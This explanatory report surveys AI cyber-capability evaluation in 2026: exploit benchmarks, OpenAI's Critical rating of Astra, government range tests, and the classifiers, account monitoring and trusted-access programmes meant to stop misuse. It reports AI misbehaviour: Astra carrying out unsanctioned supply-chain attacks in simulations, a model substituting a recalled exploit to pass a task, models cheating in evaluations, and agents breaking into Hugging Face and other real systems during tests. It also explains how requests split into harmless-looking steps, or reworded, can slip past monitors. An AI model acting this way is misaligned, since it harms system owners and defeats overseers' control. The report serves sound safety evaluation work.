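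A model sometimes gets into an ExploitGym target through a different flaw from the one in the task, so an AI judge reviews each success and accepts only those that used the intended vulnerability. This makes scores easier to interpret but understates the danger, because an attacker can use any flaw that works. ExploitGym checked its judging method against runs that experts had reviewed. However, Anthropic uses the model under test as its own judge, and a model may overlook a shortcut in its own work that another judge would notice.

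Anthropic developed a narrower test with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It uses 50 categories of crash that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla fixed in the next version. The model being tested has to work out which crashes are useful for an attack and build an exploit that copies a secret file. It attacks only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox and other outer defences that the real browser has. The model gets five attempts per category, or 250 in all. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 attempts (98.0%), compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5.

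### Finding a flaw in the first place

SEC-bench Pro measures the earlier stage of an attack, using 183 confirmed vulnerabilities in V8 and in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's equivalent. The model has to find a flaw and submit an input that triggers it. The grader tries the input on the vulnerable program, on a version with only that flaw repaired, and on the latest version. If the input works on the vulnerable program but fails on the version with only that flaw repaired, the model has probably found the right flaw.

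OpenAI found that this grader could not always trace a failure to its cause, which artificially capped scores. OpenAI added an AI agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant files stops the input from working. It also proposed the change to the benchmark's maintainer. Grading faults can therefore lower a model's score, and they affect the best models most because those models have few genuine failures left.

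Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test requires the model to find flaws in software and then exploit them. The test is named after a Google project that continually feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to see whether they crash. Anthropic selected roughly 830 starting points in 228 software projects and gives the model no clue about where the flaws are. A crash scores 0.2, and higher scores, up to 1.0, require more control over the program.

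Models that are equally good at finding flaws can differ in what they can do with them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in 78.7% of trials, close to the older Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Opus 5 (79.4%), so a benchmark that counted crashes would have shown no progress across the three models. Mythos 5.1 got the top grade on only 17 targets, about 2% of the starting points, but Mythos 5 reached that grade 13 times and Opus 5 only 4 times.

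In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, again as a less restricted version of a public model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 published vulnerabilities in CVE Rediscovery, another Anthropic benchmark, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. The relative increase is only about 10%, but the number of missed flaws fell from roughly 340 to 190, which may matter more to a defender who needs to find every flaw.

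### Working without source code

Much commercial software and nearly all malware are available to investigators only as binaries, files of instructions that a computer can run directly. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its binary. Attackers use it to look for flaws in products whose source code is secret, and defenders use it to understand malware.

SRE-Bench tests this skill on 262 binaries, compiled in different ways from 19 privately written programs. Some have protections that make them harder to read. A binary counts as solved only if the model meets six objectives. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the binaries within four attempts and Sol solved 68.7%. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens. The 262 tasks overlap, however, because a model that understands one version of a program has a head start on the others.

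Allowing a model four attempts at each task raises its score. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in four tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. When *p* is 25%, that chance is 68%, so a model could get about the same score as Sol while failing three out of four individual attempts. Extra attempts usually help less than this on real benchmarks, which mix easy and hard tasks. Counting the best attempt is reasonable if an attacker can try again without consequences, but it overstates the model's ability if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

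OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges that use components like those in OpenAI's internal systems, including programs that run code, read files or control outgoing network traffic. All but one of the flaws in these challenges are zero-days. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one. Astra broke four of the five components that run code, but only five of the fourteen file readers and one of the three network controls. OpenAI notes that further layers of protection surround these components, so breaking one would not by itself let a model escape OpenAI's systems.

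| Benchmark | Task | Size | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit a known flaw in Chrome's V8 | 41 flaws | Each of 16 steps; full marks for code execution |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw in programs, V8 or Linux | 869 tasks | Code execution through the intended flaw only |
| Firefox 147 | Exploit known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 50 crash categories | Half for partial control, full for a working exploit |
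| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two JavaScript engines | 183 flaws | An input that triggers the intended flaw |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find and exploit flaws in open-source programs | About 830 starting points | Five grades from 0.2 to 1.0 |
| CVE Rediscovery | Find published flaws again | 1,829 flaws | Rediscovering the flaw |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a binary does | 262 binaries | Meeting all six objectives |
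| Sandbox Bench | Break components that help confine a model | 22 targets | Retrieving the flag |

### How scoring changes the result

Suppose a model attacks three flaws. It achieves full code execution on the first, completes 8 of ExploitBench's 16 steps on the second, and completes 4 on the third. Under ExploitBench's partial credit, it scores 100%, 50% and 25%, an average of 58%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, as in ExploitGym, it scores 33% because it fully exploited only one of the three flaws.

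A model that completes 9 steps on every flaw gets 56% with partial credit, almost the same as the first model, but 0% under the stricter rule because it cannot break into anything. Partial credit is useful as an early warning, since a model that completes most of the steps today may complete all of them after the next round of training. All-or-nothing scoring better reflects what an attacker can do with the present model.

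Anthropic's Firefox results show the same effect in real data. If only full exploits count, Mythos 5 leads Opus 5 by 36 percentage points. If partial control earns half a mark, as in the test's grading, Mythos 5 averages about 89% and Opus 5 about 70%, a lead of 19 points. Anthropic also reports how often each model got at least partial control, which was 90.0% of the time for Mythos 5 and 87.2% for Opus 5. Opus 5 often got partial control but was much less likely than Mythos 5 to complete the exploit.

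Companies also treat repeated attempts differently, which makes their results harder to compare. On ExploitBench, OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw. It counts every step that the model completed in any of them, and gives full marks if at least one attempt achieved code execution. Astra scored 100% on this measure. Anthropic computes its percentage from three randomly chosen attempts, and also reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved code execution in 222 of 410 individual runs, or 54%. Astra's 100% can't be compared directly with this 54%, because a model that succeeded in exactly one of five attempts at every flaw would score 100% by OpenAI's method while succeeding in only 20% of its runs.

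Even one company's figures can change between reports. After Sol's release, OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring slightly to match the public leaderboard and updated the systems that run the test, which raised scores a little. OpenAI gives scores for both models in the Astra system card, so Sol's score there is better for comparing the two than the score in Sol's own card.

### When models outgrow a test

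A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI had used an internal set of capture-the-flag tasks and a benchmark called CVE-Bench to judge whether models reached its High threshold, but retired both with Astra because they had become saturated. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, which tested whether models could reproduce known vulnerabilities, for the same reason.

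A saturated test can still confirm that a model has the basic skills, but it cannot measure how far the model's ability exceeds them. If two models both solve 98% of the tasks, one may be near its limit while the other could solve much harder ones.

New tests do not stay hard for long. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure it, so Anthropic had the model look for zero-days and build exploits for them. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared soon afterwards. By September, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. SRE-Bench was nearly saturated when it first appeared in an OpenAI system card, and scores on Anthropic's Firefox test can rise by only another 2% of its range.

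OSS-Fuzz and Sandbox Bench leave much more room for models to improve. Mythos 5.1 rarely reached the top grade on OSS-Fuzz, and Astra failed on more than half of the Sandbox Bench targets. But Sandbox Bench has only 22 targets, so each one is worth 4.5 percentage points, and a small difference between two models' scores may be due to chance. Hard, realistic targets are expensive to prepare, so the most informative tests tend to be small.

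### When a model already knows the answers

A model may also get a perfect score by remembering the answers. A benchmark is contaminated when its answers, or material close to them, are in the model's training data. Cyber benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because many use real vulnerabilities. Maintainers publish the patch, researchers write about the flaw, and someone may post a working exploit. A model trained on large parts of the internet can learn all of this.

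OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, and it found one clear example. In that task, the model received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 but failed to build a working exploit from it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used that to achieve code execution. ExploitGym's judge would have rejected this result.

A model that recalls published exploits can still help an attacker, because those exploits work on unpatched software. But OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns zero-days in hardened systems, and recalling a published flaw is weak evidence that a model can find an unpublished one.

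OpenAI therefore built a replacement for ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra still achieved code execution much more often than Sol, and with far fewer tokens. During the test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. It could not have recalled these from training, because nobody had published them. The result is good evidence that Astra's skill is real, though 20 flaws in one piece of software give a less precise estimate than a larger set would.

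Anthropic's scores need similar caution. Anthropic gives the knowledge cutoff of Mythos 5.1 as June 2026, after the flaws in its Firefox test were fixed, so some of the improvement over earlier models could come from training data that described those flaws. CVE Rediscovery consists entirely of published vulnerabilities, so its headline percentage does not separate skill at finding vulnerabilities from memory of them.

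Testers can also look for recalled answers and discard them. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* describes a test of whether a model can write secure code, a defensive skill. Endor Labs, a security company, removed 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from training. Testers can still miss recall, because a model may draw on a published solution without reproducing it closely.

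SRE-Bench avoids the problem by using private programs written for the benchmark, but these may be less like the software that attackers care about. The zero-days in Sandbox Bench are realistic and, for now, new to models. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers so that they can fix them, and once the details are public, later models can learn them in training.

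## How do developers decide that a model's cyber ability is dangerous?

A benchmark score alone does not put a model over a capability threshold. For biological risks, OpenAI compares some of a model's results with numerical guide levels, such as the score that only the top fifth of human experts exceed, but it gave no such levels in its cyber assessment of Astra. Instead, it combined benchmark results with tests in which experts watched the model attack real software, then judged whether the evidence fitted the written definition of Critical. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers must also weigh how a model could help defenders.

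### The decision on Astra

OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it rated later models High too, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In early August it tested Astra, which was still in development. Based on the results and its experts' assessments, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level.

OpenAI therefore acted on suspicion, pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and starting to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It also said it would ask government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no frontier developer had committed to slowing its own model over cyber concerns before. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

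It is hard to tell how much delay the decision caused, because OpenAI had not announced a release date and part of the slowdown was a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. After the break-in, OpenAI had paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls.

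On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The first judgement is about what the model can do, and the second is about what someone could do with it once the safeguards are in place, so a Critical rating does not rule out a release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and summarised its reasons in its *Safety overview* (2026). The company's leadership relied on an internal report about the safeguards, but OpenAI published only a summary of that report because the full text could help attackers. Outsiders had two days between the rating and the release, but most of the published evidence appeared on 3 September, too late for anyone to challenge it before the release.

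To work out what the safeguards had to prevent, OpenAI wrote three catastrophic scenarios:

- An attacker develops an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system.
- An attack disrupts industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure.
- Intruders get into international financial systems and cause billions of dollars of damage.

For each scenario, OpenAI assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. It considered both small and well-funded groups, as well as attacks that Astra might start without a malicious user. Astra never attacked the decoy systems in OpenAI's own test. But AISI later reported, on 28 September, that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The decoy test covered different situations,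 so its result was a poor guide to how Astra behaved in the simulations.

### What Astra did under expert supervision

In OpenAI's expert-led tests, experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not share their knowledge or influence the direction of its research. This ruled out the ways a security researcher usually steers a model, which include suggesting ideas, choosing which part of a program to examine and stopping it when it follows a dead end. These conditions come close to the definition of Critical, which requires a model to work without human intervention.

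Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software, and common tools such as debuggers. It could also use the web and up to 64 subagents, which are additional AI agents that work on parts of a task. OpenAI ran it in Codex, its standard software for coding agents, without building a special hacking system around it.

In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several zero-days and combine them into an attack that escaped the sandbox. Opening a web page file in the browser was enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that the version Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official stable release that people use. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

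The success against the official release is much better evidence for the Critical rating. It took one more human instruction, because the experts had to tell Astra that the job was unfinished. But they did not tell it how to finish, and an attacker would have learned that the exploit was unfinished by trying it on an ordinary copy of the browser.

In the operating system test, Astra found several zero-days in a hardened configuration and built a working exploit within 12 hours. The exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, so an attacker would need some access to the computer before using it, whereas the browser attack needed only a victim who opened the file. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September describes Astra combining several flaws, but the system card describes an exploit that used one.

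OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the products' names and configurations. Withholding these details protects people who have not yet installed a fix, but it prevents outsiders from checking how well defended the targets were. OpenAI says it ran several long tests on real targets but describes the results of only two, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

### What an outside firm found

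OpenAI also gave Astra to Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tests. The most realistic, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current commercial and open-source products, including hardware. Irregular plants no flaws in these products. It gives the model a goal, such as reading protected data, and checks whether the model achieves it.

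Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular had sorted them by predicted difficulty:

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were only a rough guide. Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol's success rate was almost the same at all three lower levels.

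The flaws Astra found varied in severity. One zero-day would let an attacker read and change any data in a widely used cloud database system without logging in. Astra also found a much less serious flaw on an up-to-date phone, where an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. In another challenge, it took control of part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. A real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox.

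The second set, CyScenarioBench, tests long operations in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, compared with 6 for Sol, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27%. On a third set of 22 shorter tasks, Astra solved 20. It succeeded every time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its weakest result was in evasion, which means avoiding the target's defences and detection, a skill an attacker needs against an alert opponent. Astra succeeded at evasion 52% of the time, about the same as Sol's 51%.

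Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It also wrote that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That seems to contradict OpenAI's expert-led tests.

### How many is "many hardened systems"?

Both findings can be true, because "hardened" is a matter of degree. In OpenAI's browser test, experts chose a target they regarded as hardened and later found that it was missing protections. Irregular may have reserved "fully hardened" for systems with more defences than either of OpenAI's targets had. Neither company names its targets, so outsiders can't compare them.

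The test conditions also differed. OpenAI's experts concentrated on a few targets and gave Astra many hours, web access and dozens of subagents. Irregular ran a much broader set of 226 challenges, without access to the public internet. Spending 29 hours on each challenge, one after another, would take about nine months. A broad test better measures how often a model succeeds, while a deep test is more likely to find the hardest thing it can do.

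Seven Elite challenges are also too few to prove that Astra cannot solve such problems. If it had an independent one-in-three chance of solving each, it would still fail all seven about 6% of the time, since (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06. Failing all seven is good evidence that Astra does not routinely solve such challenges, but weaker evidence that it never could.

The harder problem is that the first condition for Critical requires a model to develop zero-day exploits in "many" hardened, critical systems, but the framework does not specify how many that is or how hardened they must be. OpenAI has described two full successes against such targets. It also had supporting evidence, including the zero-days Astra found in Chrome's JavaScript engine during a benchmark and those Irregular reported in phones and databases. The two targets were very different and each took no more than two days, so success against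 others is likely, but this is an inference from a small sample.

OpenAI had good reason to choose the stricter rating when in doubt. Wrongly rating Astra Critical would lose time and inconvenience some users, but wrongly rating it High might lead OpenAI to train and use a dangerous model without enough protection. However, the public evidence does not quite prove that Astra met the threshold if "many hardened systems" is read strictly. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have used Irregular's results to argue for High under the same wording.

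### What government testers have found

Governments run their own tests, which provide a check on developers' claims. UK AISI runs them in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs them in the United States. CAISI's agreements with frontier developers let it evaluate models before and after release.

Both institutes use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside.

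AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

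AISI revised these results in May. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that the model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates are uncertain at the top end because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its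 cyber evaluations, which adds to the uncertainty.

In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the cyber range The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the range once, while two of the American models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 achieved full code execution in none of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

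Kimi K3 was far less capable than the leading models, but the institutes concluded from one completed attack that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would let anyone run and modify it.

Open-weight models limit what a cautious developer can achieve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That estimate drew partly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Withholding a dangerous model may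 therefore give defenders only a few extra months. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the large jump of April 2026 as quickly.

The outside results in OpenAI's assessment of Astra's cyber ability came from Irregular, which had worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. OpenAI also published AISI's results on whether monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, though AISI had limited time to test this.

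### How Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a similar decision four months before OpenAI, but without a formal cyber threshold. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. It also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Anthropic justified the restriction by describing a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

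Sceptics suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were exaggerated, since a company can gain attention by calling its own product too dangerous to release. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, checked the public evidence by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only 2 or 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

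The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. The number of serious published vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools.

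Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This supports Anthropic's decision more strongly than it supports the company's description of the model. Earlier models could already help attackers find flaws, so the new danger came mainly from the ability to turn those flaws into working attacks. Defenders value that ability too, and Glasswing gave some of them access to it first.

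OpenAI's decision is easier to check, because readers can compare its evidence with a published definition. Anthropic's decision was more restrictive. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and waited until June to release a safer version of its most cyber-capable model, in what an Anthropic executive described to Axios as a deliberately more conservative launch. OpenAI released Astra widely two days after rating it Critical, but limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. A formal threshold makes it easier to notice when a company departs from its rules, but it does not necessarily lead to a more cautious decision than the company's own judgement.

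### From a test result to real damage

The browser test illustrates why OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. If the experts had stopped the test after a day, they would have recorded a failure.

AISI's tests have the same limitation. It allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. An attempt of that size cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, so a serious attacker could afford to use many more tokens. Results also become outdated quickly. Within weeks, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed twice as many attacks, although the model's name had not changed.

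Laboratory conditions can also make an attack easier, so a lower bound on a model's ability is not a lower bound on the damage it would do. AISI's ranges have no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that the designers put there. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, and it plans to add active defences to its ranges. OpenAI's experts likewise gave Astra source code, which attackers may not have for commercial products.

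Even a working exploit does damage only if someone uses it on a vulnerable system before the owner installs a fix or notices the intrusion. Sceptics of the Mythos restrictions pointed out that GPT-5.5 had scored about as well on many benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to predict disaster from a score, but it is weak evidence of safety, because GPT-5.5's safeguards may have stopped some attackers, and others may have needed more time or gone unnoticed. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

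Testing itself caused harm in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test, and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

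## How do developers keep attackers from using a model's cyber abilities?

OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, so the company was relying on safeguards to keep most users from using the abilities behind that rating. The safeguards have to prevent the three catastrophes in OpenAI's threat model: an exploit that spreads by itself, an attack on critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. An attacker is unlikely to ask the model for any of these outright.

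Someone trying to break into a widely used file server might ask a model how the program reads a certain field, then request a test that sends it malformed files. They might then ask why one of the files crashes it and how to make the crash predictable. A programmer fixing a bug could make any of these requests. OpenAI therefore assesses risk over whole operations and campaigns, and warns that a user can spread permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. An attacker might also take over the account of someone OpenAI has vetted, or a vetted user might go beyond the approved work.

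In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single reply that gets past one safeguard, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps. That reasoning is less reassuring in cybersecurity, where attackers can copy a working exploit and use it against every unpatched machine. OpenAI prioritizes jailbreaks that work for many kinds of request, but it also tracks narrower failures that would help an attacker with one important step.

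### What happens to a suspicious request

Suppose the attacker now drops the disguise and asks Astra to search the file server for unknown flaws and combine them into a working attack. Astra itself should refuse, because OpenAI trains it to turn down requests that the company's cyber policy forbids. But an agent can do harm through the commands it runs before it writes any reply. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has therefore added simulated working environments to the training, where the model has to act safely as well as answer safely. OpenAI builds the newer environments from records of real use, which makes them more realistic than wholly invented ones.

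OpenAI also trains Astra to resist jailbreaks, including ones that other AI models write. A model could learn to recognise those prompts without getting better at resisting others. To check for this, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model that it did not use for training.

Refusal training sometimes fails, so other systems check the reply while Astra is writing it. Activation classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If the pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, then resumes or ends the reply. OpenAI introduced this system with the GPT-5.6 models and reserves it for higher-risk uses. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because the patterns differ. These classifiers may be harder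 to evade with code words than filters that read only the text, since the model has to interpret the words before it can help.

OpenAI also scans every conversation with a fast topic filter, which checks only whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The filter combines several classifiers, some of which read activations too, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to a slower model that OpenAI calls the safety reasoner. The safety reasoner compares the reply with a written classification of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. Running the slower model only on flagged conversations saves computing power, because most conversations have nothing to do with hacking.

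For users without special access, the safety reasoner blocks some work that Astra's own training may allow. OpenAI's examples are large-scale vulnerability research by agents and developing exploits that chain several flaws. The request about the file server involves chaining flaws, so the safety reasoner should block the answer even if Astra has begun to help.

Several safeguards protect better than one only if they fail on different requests. If three safeguards each missed 10% of attacks, and their failures were independent, 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. If all three missed the same attacks, 10% would still get through. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

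### When an account looks suspicious

An attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again, so OpenAI also looks at the whole account. When an account reaches a set level of risk, an automated system reviews it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI looks for signs like repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. It may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests or cut off its access to advanced cyber abilities. In the most worrying cases, it suspends or bans the user.

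OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers risky. Astra normally helps with many dual-use tasks, which serve both attack and defence, but it refuses most of them under the stricter boundary. OpenAI trained both boundaries into the same model, so it can change how Astra treats one account without affecting the others. OpenAI also gives its monitoring systems more context about these users, which makes it easier to spot an attack split into harmless-looking steps.

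The stricter boundary gives OpenAI a useful option short of a ban when the evidence is uncertain. A defender who is wrongly suspected can still use Astra for ordinary programming, and an attacker has less reason to open a new account than after a ban. But the extra context covers only users who already look risky. Someone who divides the work among several new accounts may never look risky, and OpenAI cannot review what the same person asks another company's model.

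When a business builds its own service on Astra, thousands of people may reach the model through one account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole service.

Developers also need records of an account's activity to review it. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its recent models for 30 days, and customers cannot opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. These records can help reviewers connect steps a user took on different days. But keeping them reduces users' privacy, and Forrester warns business customers that governments might be able to see data kept for safety monitoring.

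All of these safeguards depend on the developer being the one who runs the model. Someone who stole Astra's weights could run the model without classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI therefore encrypts saved copies of the model, limits who can use them, restricts outgoing network traffic and watches for attempts to copy the weights. Developers also monitor and restrict their models to guard against the models acting without authorisation.

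### One model under two names

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic began selling one model under two names in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this arrangement for versions 5.1 and 5.2.

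According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 passes flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them, and the system notifies the user. The cyber classifier covers writing exploits, reconnaissance (gathering information about a target), searching for flaws, and lateral movement (going from one machine to others on the same network). An attacker therefore gains less by asking for the stages of an attack one at a time.

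The same breadth affects defenders, who also search for flaws and test whether an intruder could move through their networks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it a major challenge to build safeguards that are both strong and precise enough, because the same cyber skills can help or harm. For Fable 5, the company accepted less precise safeguards in order to make them stronger.

Passing requests to Opus 4.8 reduces the drawbacks of this choice, because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, though a worse one. An attacker gets only the help the older model can give, and Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. However, Opus 4.6, which is older still, completed half of AISI's simulated network attack on average. The design removes only the additional danger from the newest model, so Opus 4.8 still needs its own safeguards.

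When Anthropic notifies users that it has switched models, attackers learn which requests set off the classifier and can try different wording. Switching silently would reveal less to attackers, but honest customers would not know which model had done their work.

Fable 5's classifiers also flag distillation, which is collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic wants to keep models with nearly equal abilities from spreading without safeguards. Anthropic's account reviews and classifiers would not cover a successful copy, just as they would not cover stolen weights.

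### Who gets fewer restrictions

No classifier can reliably tell from a request alone whether the person is attacking a system or protecting it. Many defenders were facing high refusal rates from frontier models by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Trusted access programmes address this problem by having the developer vet people or organisations and give those it approves a version of the model with fewer restrictions.

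OpenAI introduced the two levels of its Daybreak programme in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general models for work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, and is for teams with permission to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks on a system.

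Organisations and individuals can apply for access. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, restricts them to approved uses and requires legal declarations. From September 2026 it also required individual accounts to use hardware security keys, small devices that users need to log in. These make it harder for an attacker to take over a defender's account, which would otherwise be an easy way to avoid the vetting. OpenAI also restricts access for high-risk organisations and places.

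The two levels differ greatly in what they allow. When OpenAI tested requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On a separate set of more advanced requests, including ones for exploit chains and ways around login checks, Astra with Daybreak Blue completed only 3.5%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Daybreak Red model, had completed 95.0% of such requests in August.

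One of OpenAI's example requests is for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that can keep a person logged in to websites. A security tester might need this program to show what malware could steal, but a thief could use it to get into someone's accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused this request even with Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it.

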